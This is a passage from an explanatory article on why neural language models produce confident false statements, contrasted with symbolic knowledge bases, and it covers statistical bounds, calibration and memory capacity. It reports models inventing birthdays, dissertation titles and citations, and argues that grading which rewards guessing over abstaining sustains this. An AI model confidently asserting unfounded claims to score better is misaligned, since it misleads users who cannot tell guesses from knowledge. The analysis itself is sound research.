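# Causes of factual hallucination in neural language models compared with symbolic systems

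## Factual errors in systems that learn and systems that look up

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and it answers a question by producing a likely continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Much of what they produce is correct, but some of it is factual hallucination, which is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false about the world. A symbolic system is an older kind of program that stores facts as explicit records and derives answers from them by written rules. Symbolic systems also make mistakes, but usually by returning nothing or repeating an incorrect entry. Researchers disagree about what causes language models to hallucinate, and comparing them with symbolic systems helps to distinguish the possible causes.

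In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a small test that shows a simple case of neural error. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt requested an answer in day-month form, and only if the model knew the date. The model gave a date in the requested form on all three attempts, despite this condition, answering 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Even a reader who didn't know the date could tell that at least two were wrong, because the three answers differ.

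### How a language model arrives at a date

DeepSeek-V3 handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; DEEPSEEK, for instance, might split into D, EEP, SEE and K. Given all the tokens so far, the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. So the probability of a whole text is a product, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use as their definition of next-word prediction:

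p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

The prompt in the birthday test asks for a date as DD-MM, so two-digit numbers should get most of the probability for the first position in the answer. For Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears often in the training text, nearly all of that probability would fall on the correct day. For someone whose birthday appears once or never, it would spread over many days, and one of them, say 15, would be drawn. The network then runs again with "15" in place and adds a hyphen, then a month, which completes a well-formed date. Three draws from a spread-out distribution will usually give three different dates. This account is a reconstruction, since Kalai and colleagues reported the answers and not the probabilities, but it fits what they saw.

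The network can also produce "I don't know", but only when that string of tokens has a high enough probability. It does not look up a birthday in a list and find the entry blank.

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the learned numbers that hold everything the model retains from its training. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The parameters got their values mainly in pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a large body of text. For DeepSeek-V3, this text was 14.8 trillion tokens long. It came from web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the company's later reasoning model. The training procedure repeatedly compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable.

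None of the sentences in this text is labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first Kalai paper, explains the consequences using pets as an example. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so a network that has seen enough text gets them right. But pets' birthdays follow no pattern, so even if someone correctly labelled millions of pet photographs with the animals' birthdays, no algorithm could learn to work out the date from a new photograph.

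Pretraining produces a base model, which works as an autocomplete system. Given "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…", it will tend to supply a date, because dates follow such words in ordinary text. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. For DeepSeek-V3, this included supervised fine-tuning, in which the network imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours used to train the model. The version that gave three wrong birthdays had already been post-trained, so post-training had not removed the error.

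### The same question put to a knowledge base

Now suppose that a university department keeps a knowledge base, a symbolic store of facts in which each individual has its own identifier. This one covers four invented people, two of whom share a name. Each record consists of a subject, a relation and an object:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | name | Ines Varga |
| p1 | birthday | 4 November |
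| p1 | supervised | p3 |
| p2 | name | Ines Varga |
| p2 | birthday | 19 May |
| p3 | name | Tomas Leary |
| p3 | birthday | 2 February |
| p3 | supervised | p4 |
| p4 | name | Oda Brandt |

There is also one written rule: if X supervised Y, and Y supervised Z, then X is an academic grandparent of Z.

To find Tomas Leary's birthday, the program looks for a subject with that name and gets p3. It then looks for a record that starts with p3 and "birthday", and gets 2 February. Repeating the query gives the same date. Two subjects are named Ines Varga, so the program returns 4 November for p1 and 19 May for p2, and the user has to decide which Ines Varga they meant. The search can't swap the two dates, because each is in a record with its owner's identifier.

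Queries work in either direction. The program can use the single record "p1 supervised p3" to answer both "Whom did p1 supervise?" and "Who supervised p3?" The rule also lets it derive facts that nobody entered. To find the academic grandparent of Oda Brandt (p4), the program looks up p4's supervisor, p3, and then p3's supervisor, p1. A user can check the two records behind the answer.

Oda Brandt's birthday is missing from the records. The program looks for a record that starts with p4 and "birthday", finds none and returns an empty result, which a designer may choose to display as "I don't know". The search has no step that could produce a date such as 15-06.

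A symbolic system's designers must separately decide how it interprets an empty result. Suppose the records don't include Oda Brandt's birthday, and a user asks whether it is 7 March. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever is not recorded counts as false, so the program answers no. It would give the same answer for all 366 possible dates, so 365 answers would be correct and one would be a false statement caused by the gap in the records. Under the open-world assumption, whatever the records neither contain nor rule out counts as unknown, so the program would answer "unknown" for every date.

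Neither convention is always right. If the department registers every supervision, the absence of a "supervised" record for p2 is good evidence that the second Ines Varga supervised nobody, and "no" is a better answer than "unknown". The closed-world assumption treats the records as complete, so it is only as reliable as they are complete.

The toy program's task is easy because someone chose the relations, typed in the records and turned each question into a query. If that person had mistyped Tomas Leary's birthday, the program would return the same wrong date every time, and knowledge bases can go wrong in other ways too. The program also answers only a very narrow range of questions. Kalai and colleagues use a similar system to answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They imagine a question-answer database joined to a calculator, which can give the chemical symbol for gold or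 the sum of 3 and 8 and returns "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system never hallucinates if its entries are correct, which refutes the claim. But it can't draft a letter or summarise a report, so it isn't much of a replacement for a chatbot.

A fairer comparison gives both systems the same source material. Kalai and colleagues consider publication titles, which tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies. False citations have nonetheless been a prominent kind of hallucination. They write that a neural network is less reliable here than a database of titles filled from the training data. If so, missing text can't fully explain the errors, and how a system stores facts also matters.

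### What counts as a factual hallucination

In the definition at the start, "plausible" excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce. "Presented as fact" excludes fiction on request and abstention, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. The distinction matters in practice because a confident false answer, unlike an uncertain one, gives readers no warning to check it.

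The third part, "false about the world", sets one standard for judging an answer, but there are others. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering may not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that calling an answer a hallucination means little without specifying a reference world, which determines what is true, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. For factual hallucination, the reference world is the real one. Once both are specified, each claim in an answer can be classed as true, false or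 unknown, and an answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

Contradicting a supplied document is different from making a factual error. Liu and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a company exceeded analysts' expectations, when the article reported that it missed them. The summary is unfaithful, and would be even if the article were wrong. A faithful summary of a mistaken article does what the user wanted but repeats the article's error.

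Errors copied from the training data are harder to classify. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and, in a series of case studies, traced false claims back to the pretraining text. When models wrote code that called on non-existent software packages, the names of those packages often appeared in that text. A copied error is plausible, presented as fact and false, so it meets the definition. But it needs little explaining. A symbolic program with a typo in its records makes the same kind of error, which programmers have long called "garbage in, garbage out". Some researchers would not count copied errors as hallucinations, because they compare the answer with the training text instead of the world. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, likewise argues for keeping hallucination and factuality apart. Under any of these definitions,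 false statements that no training text contained still need explaining.

Language models also make reasoning errors when the prompt contains everything needed to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3, and other models went as high as 7. The correct answer is 1. The models probably miscount because they receive tokens and not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Writing out the reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a person's birthday. Some surveys still classify both kinds of error as hallucination. For example, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes logically contradictory content along with factual error.

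Lying, finally, takes a speaker who believes one thing and asserts another in order to deceive. Three inconsistent birthdays are no evidence of that.

Several writers dislike the word "hallucination" because nothing in the process resembles a false perception. One alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist however the question is reworded. In their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because the models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature website, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and that ChatGPT isn't one. The objection seems fair, but it applies about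 equally to "confabulation" and "hallucination", both of which began as descriptions of people. Most of the literature uses "hallucination", and none of the arguments about causes depends on the choice of word.

### Naming nothing, and naming the wrong one

Reference here means the link between a name or description and the particular person, thing or document it stands for, not a bibliographic citation. In the toy knowledge base, identifiers make this link, with p1 standing for one Ines Varga and p2 for the other. In a model's answer, only the words can make the link, and sometimes they don't refer to anything that exists.

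Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, gave a plausible title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The other two gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", supposedly from Harvard in 2005, and "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", supposedly from MIT in 2007. None had the right title or year. Newer models also gave wrong answers about an obscure abbreviation. When Kalai and colleagues asked in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

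Binding, a separate problem, means keeping each attribute attached to the right individual. Liu and colleagues illustrate its failure with an answer that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The answer correctly describes his novels as exploring alienation and surrealism, but Jon Fosse won the prize that year. In the terms of the knowledge base, the right object is attached to the wrong subject. Ravichander and colleagues found a similar error in actual model output, where models credited US senators with colleges they had not attended, even though the correct college was often in the training data.

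*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly distinguishes factual contradiction, where an answer gets a real entity or relation wrong, from factual fabrication, where established knowledge cannot confirm the claim. The match is only rough, because a claim that nobody can confirm may deserve the label "unknown" rather than "false". Liu and colleagues use "unknown" for a made-up population figure for Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film. They mark the accompanying invented capital "false" because Freedonia has no capital in the document supplied to the model.

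The three birthdays the model gave for Kalai are hard to classify as either misattributed or invented. Many people were born on 15 June, so the model may have attached someone else's birthday to Kalai, or it may have generated the date without drawing on any particular person's. The answer would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what was in the training text, what the parameters kept of it and what the question drew out of them, and the explanations differ on these points.

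### Five candidate causes

Researchers have offered five main explanations, and more than one of them may hold for the same wrong answer.

The argument from rare facts is that a birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training text once or never, so a base model that fits the text well must get some birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved this for an idealised case. The argument from limited memory is that a fixed number of parameters cannot hold every detail of trillions of tokens, so the network produces likely-looking substitutes for the details it did not keep. On the faulty-recall account, the parameters contain the fact, but the wording of the question does not bring it out. The argument from missing records is that a language model has no identifiers like p1 and p2 and no search that can come back empty, so nothing in its design ties a date to its owner or marks a date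 as missing. The argument from rewards is that training and testing give credit for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so guessing a stranger's birthday, which is right once in 365 tries, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

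## The statistical argument that rare facts lead to false answers

Kalai's birthday appeared in few or no training documents, which helps explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for it. But a program that lacks a fact could answer that it doesn't know. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains why a language model may give a false answer instead. It proves that, under certain conditions, a model that fits its training text well will make statements about facts absent from that text, roughly as often as such facts appear in new text, and that nearly all of those statements will be false. Kalai and colleagues extended this result in 2025.

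### Facts that no pattern predicts

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If the training text omits that lunch, a model cannot infer from the rest of the text what Wilkins ate. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 is a systematic fact. A network that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen it, so there is no statistical reason for errors on such facts.

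The lunch sentence also shows how good prediction can produce false statements. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is working as intended. If the same probabilities generate whole sentences about who ate what and where, almost every sentence will be false.

Facts vary in how arbitrary they are. Some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and a network could learn this habit and make fewer mistakes about their lunches. Birthdays are almost purely arbitrary because they follow no pattern.

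### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. A hundred well-known people appear eight times each, and 200 others appear once each. How likely is the next birthday statement from the same source to be about someone new?

People absent from the collection can't be counted, but the number of people who appear once can be used to estimate what share of future statements will concern absent people. If one of the 1,000 statements is drawn at random, the chance that its subject appears in none of the other 999 is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A new statement relates to the 1,000 in almost the same way as the drawn statement relates to the other 999, so about 20% of future statements should concern people not yet seen. This method is called Good-Turing estimation. Alan Turing devised it, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Statisticians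 call the share it estimates the missing mass.

The estimate can be rough for small samples. At 99% confidence, the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues cite places it within about 19 percentage points of the true value for 1,000 statements and within 0.6 points for a million.

Kalai and Vempala use the term "monofact rate" for the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, and the later papers use "singleton rate". The rate is a share of statements, not people, so it is 20% in the example even though two-thirds of the people appear exactly once.

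Suppose a model learns from these statements and then writes its own birthday statements. For its output to resemble the source, about 20% of its statements must be about new people. The model has no evidence about their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong. So about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of its statements will be false.

These errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The 200 people who appear once only indicate how many others are missing. Their own birthdays are in the text, so a model with a perfect memory would reproduce them. This is easy to miss because Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The argument does not explain why a model misstates a birthday that its training text did contain.

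### The bound for calibrated models

A model could avoid all these errors by never mentioning anyone new. Kalai and Vempala rule this out by requiring the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if, on average, the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability.

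This condition applies to statements, however they are worded, not to tokens. Trigram models, an older kind that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produce gibberish, which is too implausible to count as hallucination. Calibration is also a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

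For a calibrated or nearly calibrated model, the simplest form of the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is how far the model departs from calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final term allows for sampling error and is tiny for a large corpus.

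The term with the 300 matters more. If a lunch can combine any of 1,000 foods with any of 1,000 places, one combination in a million is true, and the term is 0.0003. For birthdays, with 364 false dates to every true one, it is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting 0.82 from a monofact rate of 0.20 gives a negative number, so at this level of confidence the 2023 bound implies nothing about birthdays, a problem the 2025 theorem fixes.

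In general, this bound cannot be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training text, usually repeats one of them, and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is very nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate does not exceed the monofact rate.

The proof assumes conditions that are in some ways easier than real ones, namely that each document contains at most one fact, every fact is true and the world never changes. The assumption most open to challenge is regularity, which holds that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. A looser version allows some unseen statements to be several times more likely than average, but gives a weaker bound. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of the same bounds, shows that without the assumption about frequency,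 the bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually rules nothing out.

### From generating statements to checking them

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues start instead from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If no method could use a training text to tell true birthdays from false ones, no model trained on that text could reliably produce true ones.

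The argument starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The number of statements in each is |V| and |E|. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the statements in E.

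The next step is a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels a test item "valid" or "error". A coin toss decides whether the item is a valid statement drawn from p or an error picked uniformly from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier by answering "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Since 1/|E| is the chance of picking any particular error, this rule compares the statement's probability under the model with its probability under random error. The share of test items that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv.

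The two error rates are related as follows:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The remaining symbol, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. If A is the set of all statements above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between the probability the model gives A and A's probability in the training distribution.

An invented example shows why the inequality holds. A village has 100 people. In text about the village, 10% of statements are "I don't know" and 90% are correct birthdays, with each villager mentioned equally often. The training corpus includes the birthdays of 80 villagers. There are 101 valid statements and 36,400 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/36,400. A model that fits this text well gives 10% of its probability to "I don't know", 72% to the 80 birthdays it has seen, and 18% to the other 20 villagers, spread evenly over all 365 dates for each.

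Each of those spread-out statements has a probability of 0.009/365, or about 1/40,600, which is below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects every date for the 20 villagers, including the right ones. Their true birthdays make up 18% of the text and so 9% of the test items, which makes err_iiv 0.09. Because the model is calibrated at the threshold, it also assigns 18% of its probability to statements below the threshold. At most 101 of those statements are true, each with a probability of at most 1/36,400, so true statements account for at most about 0.3% and false ones for at least 17.7%.

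A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false statement. Each such statement adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. The model generates it with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv, and the inequality still holds.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over statements x from the training distribution. Suppose the statements above the threshold get 90% of the model's probability but make up only 82% of the text. Scaling their probabilities down a little, and the others up to compensate, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to the scaling factor s has magnitude exactly δ at s = 1. If δ is not zero, adjusting s alone would therefore lower the loss, so no such improvement remains once training has reached a minimum.

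The network must be flexible enough to make that adjustment, which is a mild requirement for a large one. A stronger assumption is that the loss is averaged over the whole distribution rather than over the documents in the corpus. A network that memorised its documents too closely could score well on them and still be badly miscalibrated.

Some direct evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so. Kalai and Vempala reprint the plots but caution that calibration on an exam differs from the calibration in their theorem, which often takes too much computation to measure because a fact can be worded in so many ways. The 2025 version is easier to check, since an auditor can estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and generated samples exceed the threshold.

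### Questions and abstentions

The village model makes statements unprompted, but people ask chatbots questions. Kalai and colleagues therefore give each prompt c, such as a question about one person's birthday, a set of possible answers, one of which is chosen at random to be correct. Each time the prompt appears in the training text, it is followed by the correct answer with a fixed probability, which can differ between prompts, and otherwise by "I don't know". A prompt is a singleton if it appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

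For any algorithm that learns from those examples, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term that made the earlier bound useless has fallen from 300/364 to 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The sampling term is small only when there is a lot of data. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million. It gives no guarantee for the 1,000 statements of the earlier example, although the reasoning behind the 20% estimate still applies.

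The theorem also gives an upper bound. There is an efficient, calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, which is 20.0% for the billion examples. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random on the other questions.

A network cannot depend on a birthday that is missing from its training text, so the proof can treat the missing dates as if they were drawn at random after training. On those dates, any classifier does no better on average than a coin toss, so its error rate is one half. These errors amount to half the missing mass, and the factor of 2 in the inequality raises this to the full missing mass.

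Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text would not solve the problem. Suppose people who are asked for a villager's birthday give the date 90% of the time and say they don't know 10% of the time. Under the theorem's set-up, a calibrated model reproduces those proportions whether or not its own training text contained the date, because it learns how often other people abstain, not which facts it lacks itself.

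### What the proofs do and do not assume

Both theorems assume that the training text contains no errors, so the false answers they predict must have another cause. Real text contains many errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to push models' error rates higher.

The theorems also make no assumption about the network's architecture. Kalai and colleagues argue that generating text word by word makes no statistical difference, because any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a product of next-word probabilities. They are responding to a popular explanation that models hallucinate because they write one word at a time, and so have no truthful way to finish once they have produced "Adam Kalai was born on". They accept that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

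The theorem with prompts assumes that training examples resemble ideal dialogues, with the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and expect the mismatch to cause more errors, which is plausible but not part of the proof. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious about their own idealisations, allowing that real text, with several facts to a document, might reduce the minimum hallucination rate, in which case their bounds would not apply.

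### Two systems that never err

Two simple systems have an error rate of zero, and any correct theorem has to allow for them. One answers "I don't know" to everything. The other only reproduces statements from its corpus, which is assumed to be free of errors. In the village, the inequality works out as follows:

| System | 2 · err_iiv | Ratio of valid statements to errors | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
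|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the text and guesses for 20 villagers | 0.180 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Always abstains | 0.900 | 0.003 | 0.900 | −0.003 | 0 |
| Copies its corpus | 0.180 | 0.003 | 0.180 | −0.003 | 0 |

The abstaining system puts all its probability on a statement that makes up 10% of the text, so δ is 0.9. The copying system puts all its probability on statements that make up 82% of the text, so δ is 0.18, the share of the text about the 20 missing villagers. Both systems avoid error only by being miscalibrated. They also fail as predictors of new text, because they give zero probability to true statements about those villagers, which makes the loss on those statements infinite.

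In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) run a similar check and find no miscalibration in the copying system. Their result differs because their version draws at random from all valid statements, which assumes that the training data contained every one. No birthdays are then missing, so the theorem predicts no errors.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

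The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala write that it should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 paper is more direct, with a heading that limits the inevitability to base models. Its example of a system that avoids hallucination is the question-answer database joined to a calculator, which resembles the copying system in terms of the inequality. It never errs, so its δ must be large, and δ is large because ordinary text contains many things that the database never produces.

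The theorems show that a system facing missing facts can't both match the distribution of text and avoid false statements. Pretraining pushes a model towards matching the distribution. Post-training can move a model away from that match, and Kalai and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version that aligned models, meaning those trained further to behave as users want, should be poorly calibrated.

That conclusion sounds perverse because "calibrated" has a different everyday meaning. Most people would call a chatbot well calibrated if it answers when it is probably right and otherwise says "I don't know", because its users then have a good idea of how far to trust it. Under these theorems, such a chatbot is miscalibrated because it abstains far more often than the people who wrote its training text did.

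Hallucination is inevitable in a trivial sense, because most language models give every string of tokens some positive probability and so will produce a falsehood sooner or later. Kalai and Vempala point out that this hardly matters if the probability of a falsehood is small enough, so they wanted a bound on the rate. *Innovation* likewise separates the existence of hallucinations from their rate.

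The theorems can explain how DeepSeek-V3 acquired the tendency to guess, but they alone don't explain why post-training left that tendency in place. The 2025 paper attributes this to the way developers grade their models.

### Breadth against validity

A separate line of theory reaches a similar trade-off without assuming calibration. A learner sees a stream of examples from an unknown language, here meaning any set of valid strings, and knows only that the language is on some list of candidates. It must produce new strings from that language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) recount in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan found an algorithm that eventually produces only valid strings for every countable list of candidates, even though identifying the true language is often impossible.

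The algorithm succeeds by being cautious. Suppose the language consists of all the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the first example is 12. Multiples of 12 are valid whatever the number is, so the learner can safely output 24, 36 and 48. But if the number is 4, this strategy will never produce 16, which is also valid. Outputting 16 would be an error if the number were 3. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm shows the same tradeoff over time. Its output starts out broad but sometimes invalid, and narrows as it becomes valid. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

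More examples soon settle the question for multiples, but they never do for broad classes of languages. For those classes, according to Kalai and colleagues' summary of both papers, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or miss some valid ones. Under Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas's strict definition of breadth, the chance that the model can produce every unseen valid string must approach 1 as the training data grows.

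*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how much of a language a learner can cover (its breadth) when it is allowed errors at a fixed rate. For every combination of breadth and error rate, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which a learner can achieve that combination but no stricter one. It leaves open when a learner can gain breadth by hallucinating more.

These results support the statistical argument because they show that the conflict does not depend on one definition of calibration. They are further from practice, however, because they describe what happens as the number of examples grows without limit and mostly ignore how much computation is needed. Unlike the singleton rate, they also give no estimate of how often a model trained on a particular corpus will be wrong.

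### How far the argument reaches

Applying the estimate to a real model requires the singleton rate of its training text for each kind of fact, and the papers offer only informed guesses. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about things like lunches might appear once, and Kalai and colleagues note that a birthday might appear only once, in an obituary. Even a corpus the size of the web can contain facts that appear only once, because developers work hard to remove duplicates and because in many natural collections a constant fraction of items appears once however large the collection grows. Public meeting notes, for example, are full of details that nobody repeats. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments comparing hallucination with the singleton rate largely confirm the predicted relationship.

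When the singleton rate is near zero, the bound is uninformative. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Publications also tend to appear many times, but models have often invented them. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which give only a minimum hallucination rate, but the theorems don't explain this well-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be limited capacity. A network may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters have to store much more than article titles.

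## The argument from limited memory

Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause of invented citations. Limited capacity could make a model misstate even a fact that appeared many times in its training text. Unlike the argument from rare facts, this explanation applies even when the training text contains every fact.

### How much a parameter can hold

Information theory measures storage in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so a birthday, with 365 possible dates, takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used bits to measure how much knowledge a network holds. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and trained networks from scratch on their biographies. Because the details were random, a network could get them right only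 by storing them, so the researchers could use its accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk text caused a larger loss. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts presented 100 times fell 20-fold, although starting each useful passage with a special marker reduced the loss to 2-fold.

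Later estimates vary with the task. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per parameter for strings of random tokens, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 for random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This does not avoid the limit, because every person or place in their data has its own row in the embedding table, which lists the numbers representing each token. In the largest test, this table held 99% of the parameters. Counting all the parameters gives 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger sets of facts, close to the original estimate.

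At 2 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters could hold about 1.3 trillion bits. That is nearly 100 times Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of what English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. It is also less than a tenth of a bit for each of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the model's training text. Much of that text is repetitive or predictable, so the per-token figure exaggerates the shortage, but a model this size clearly can't keep every detail.

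There is some evidence that size limits knowledge in real models too. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 93 models with known parameter counts on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did not score significantly better than older ones of the same size, even though models have improved quickly at reasoning. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of 38 models, also links recall to size. Larger models usually get more training text, so size alone may not explain these correlations. Li's score also counts only correct answers, so it does not distinguish "I don't know" from a false answer.

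### Superposition and interference

A database that runs out of space can reject the next record and keep the others intact. A network may instead store facts less distinctly, because many facts share the same parameters. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property, such as "is a city", that the network represents as a direction in the space of its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text.

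In two dimensions, a network can represent two features at right angles and read each without disturbing the other. If it adds a third and spaces all three 120 degrees apart, turning one fully on changes the readings of the other two by −0.5, an effect called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks.

Extra dimensions reduce the problem, though less than people often suppose. The Welch bound, a standard inequality, puts the typical overlap between 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions at 0.1 or more, equivalent to an angle of about 84 degrees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) wrongly repeats a popular estimate that these directions can all be at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to one another. With an overlap of 0.1, one stray feature would barely matter, but 25 unrelated features active together would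 add noise about half as strong as the signal.

Networks can reduce interference by overlapping features that rarely occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can even help when features are correlated, because each then reinforces the other. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. If correct, the hypothesis would help explain why stored facts become confused, but it doesn't predict how often a model will state something false.

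### Recognising facts on a list

Guo and Li (2026) make such a prediction in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They ask why a model with limited memory would confidently assert falsehoods when it could forget instead.

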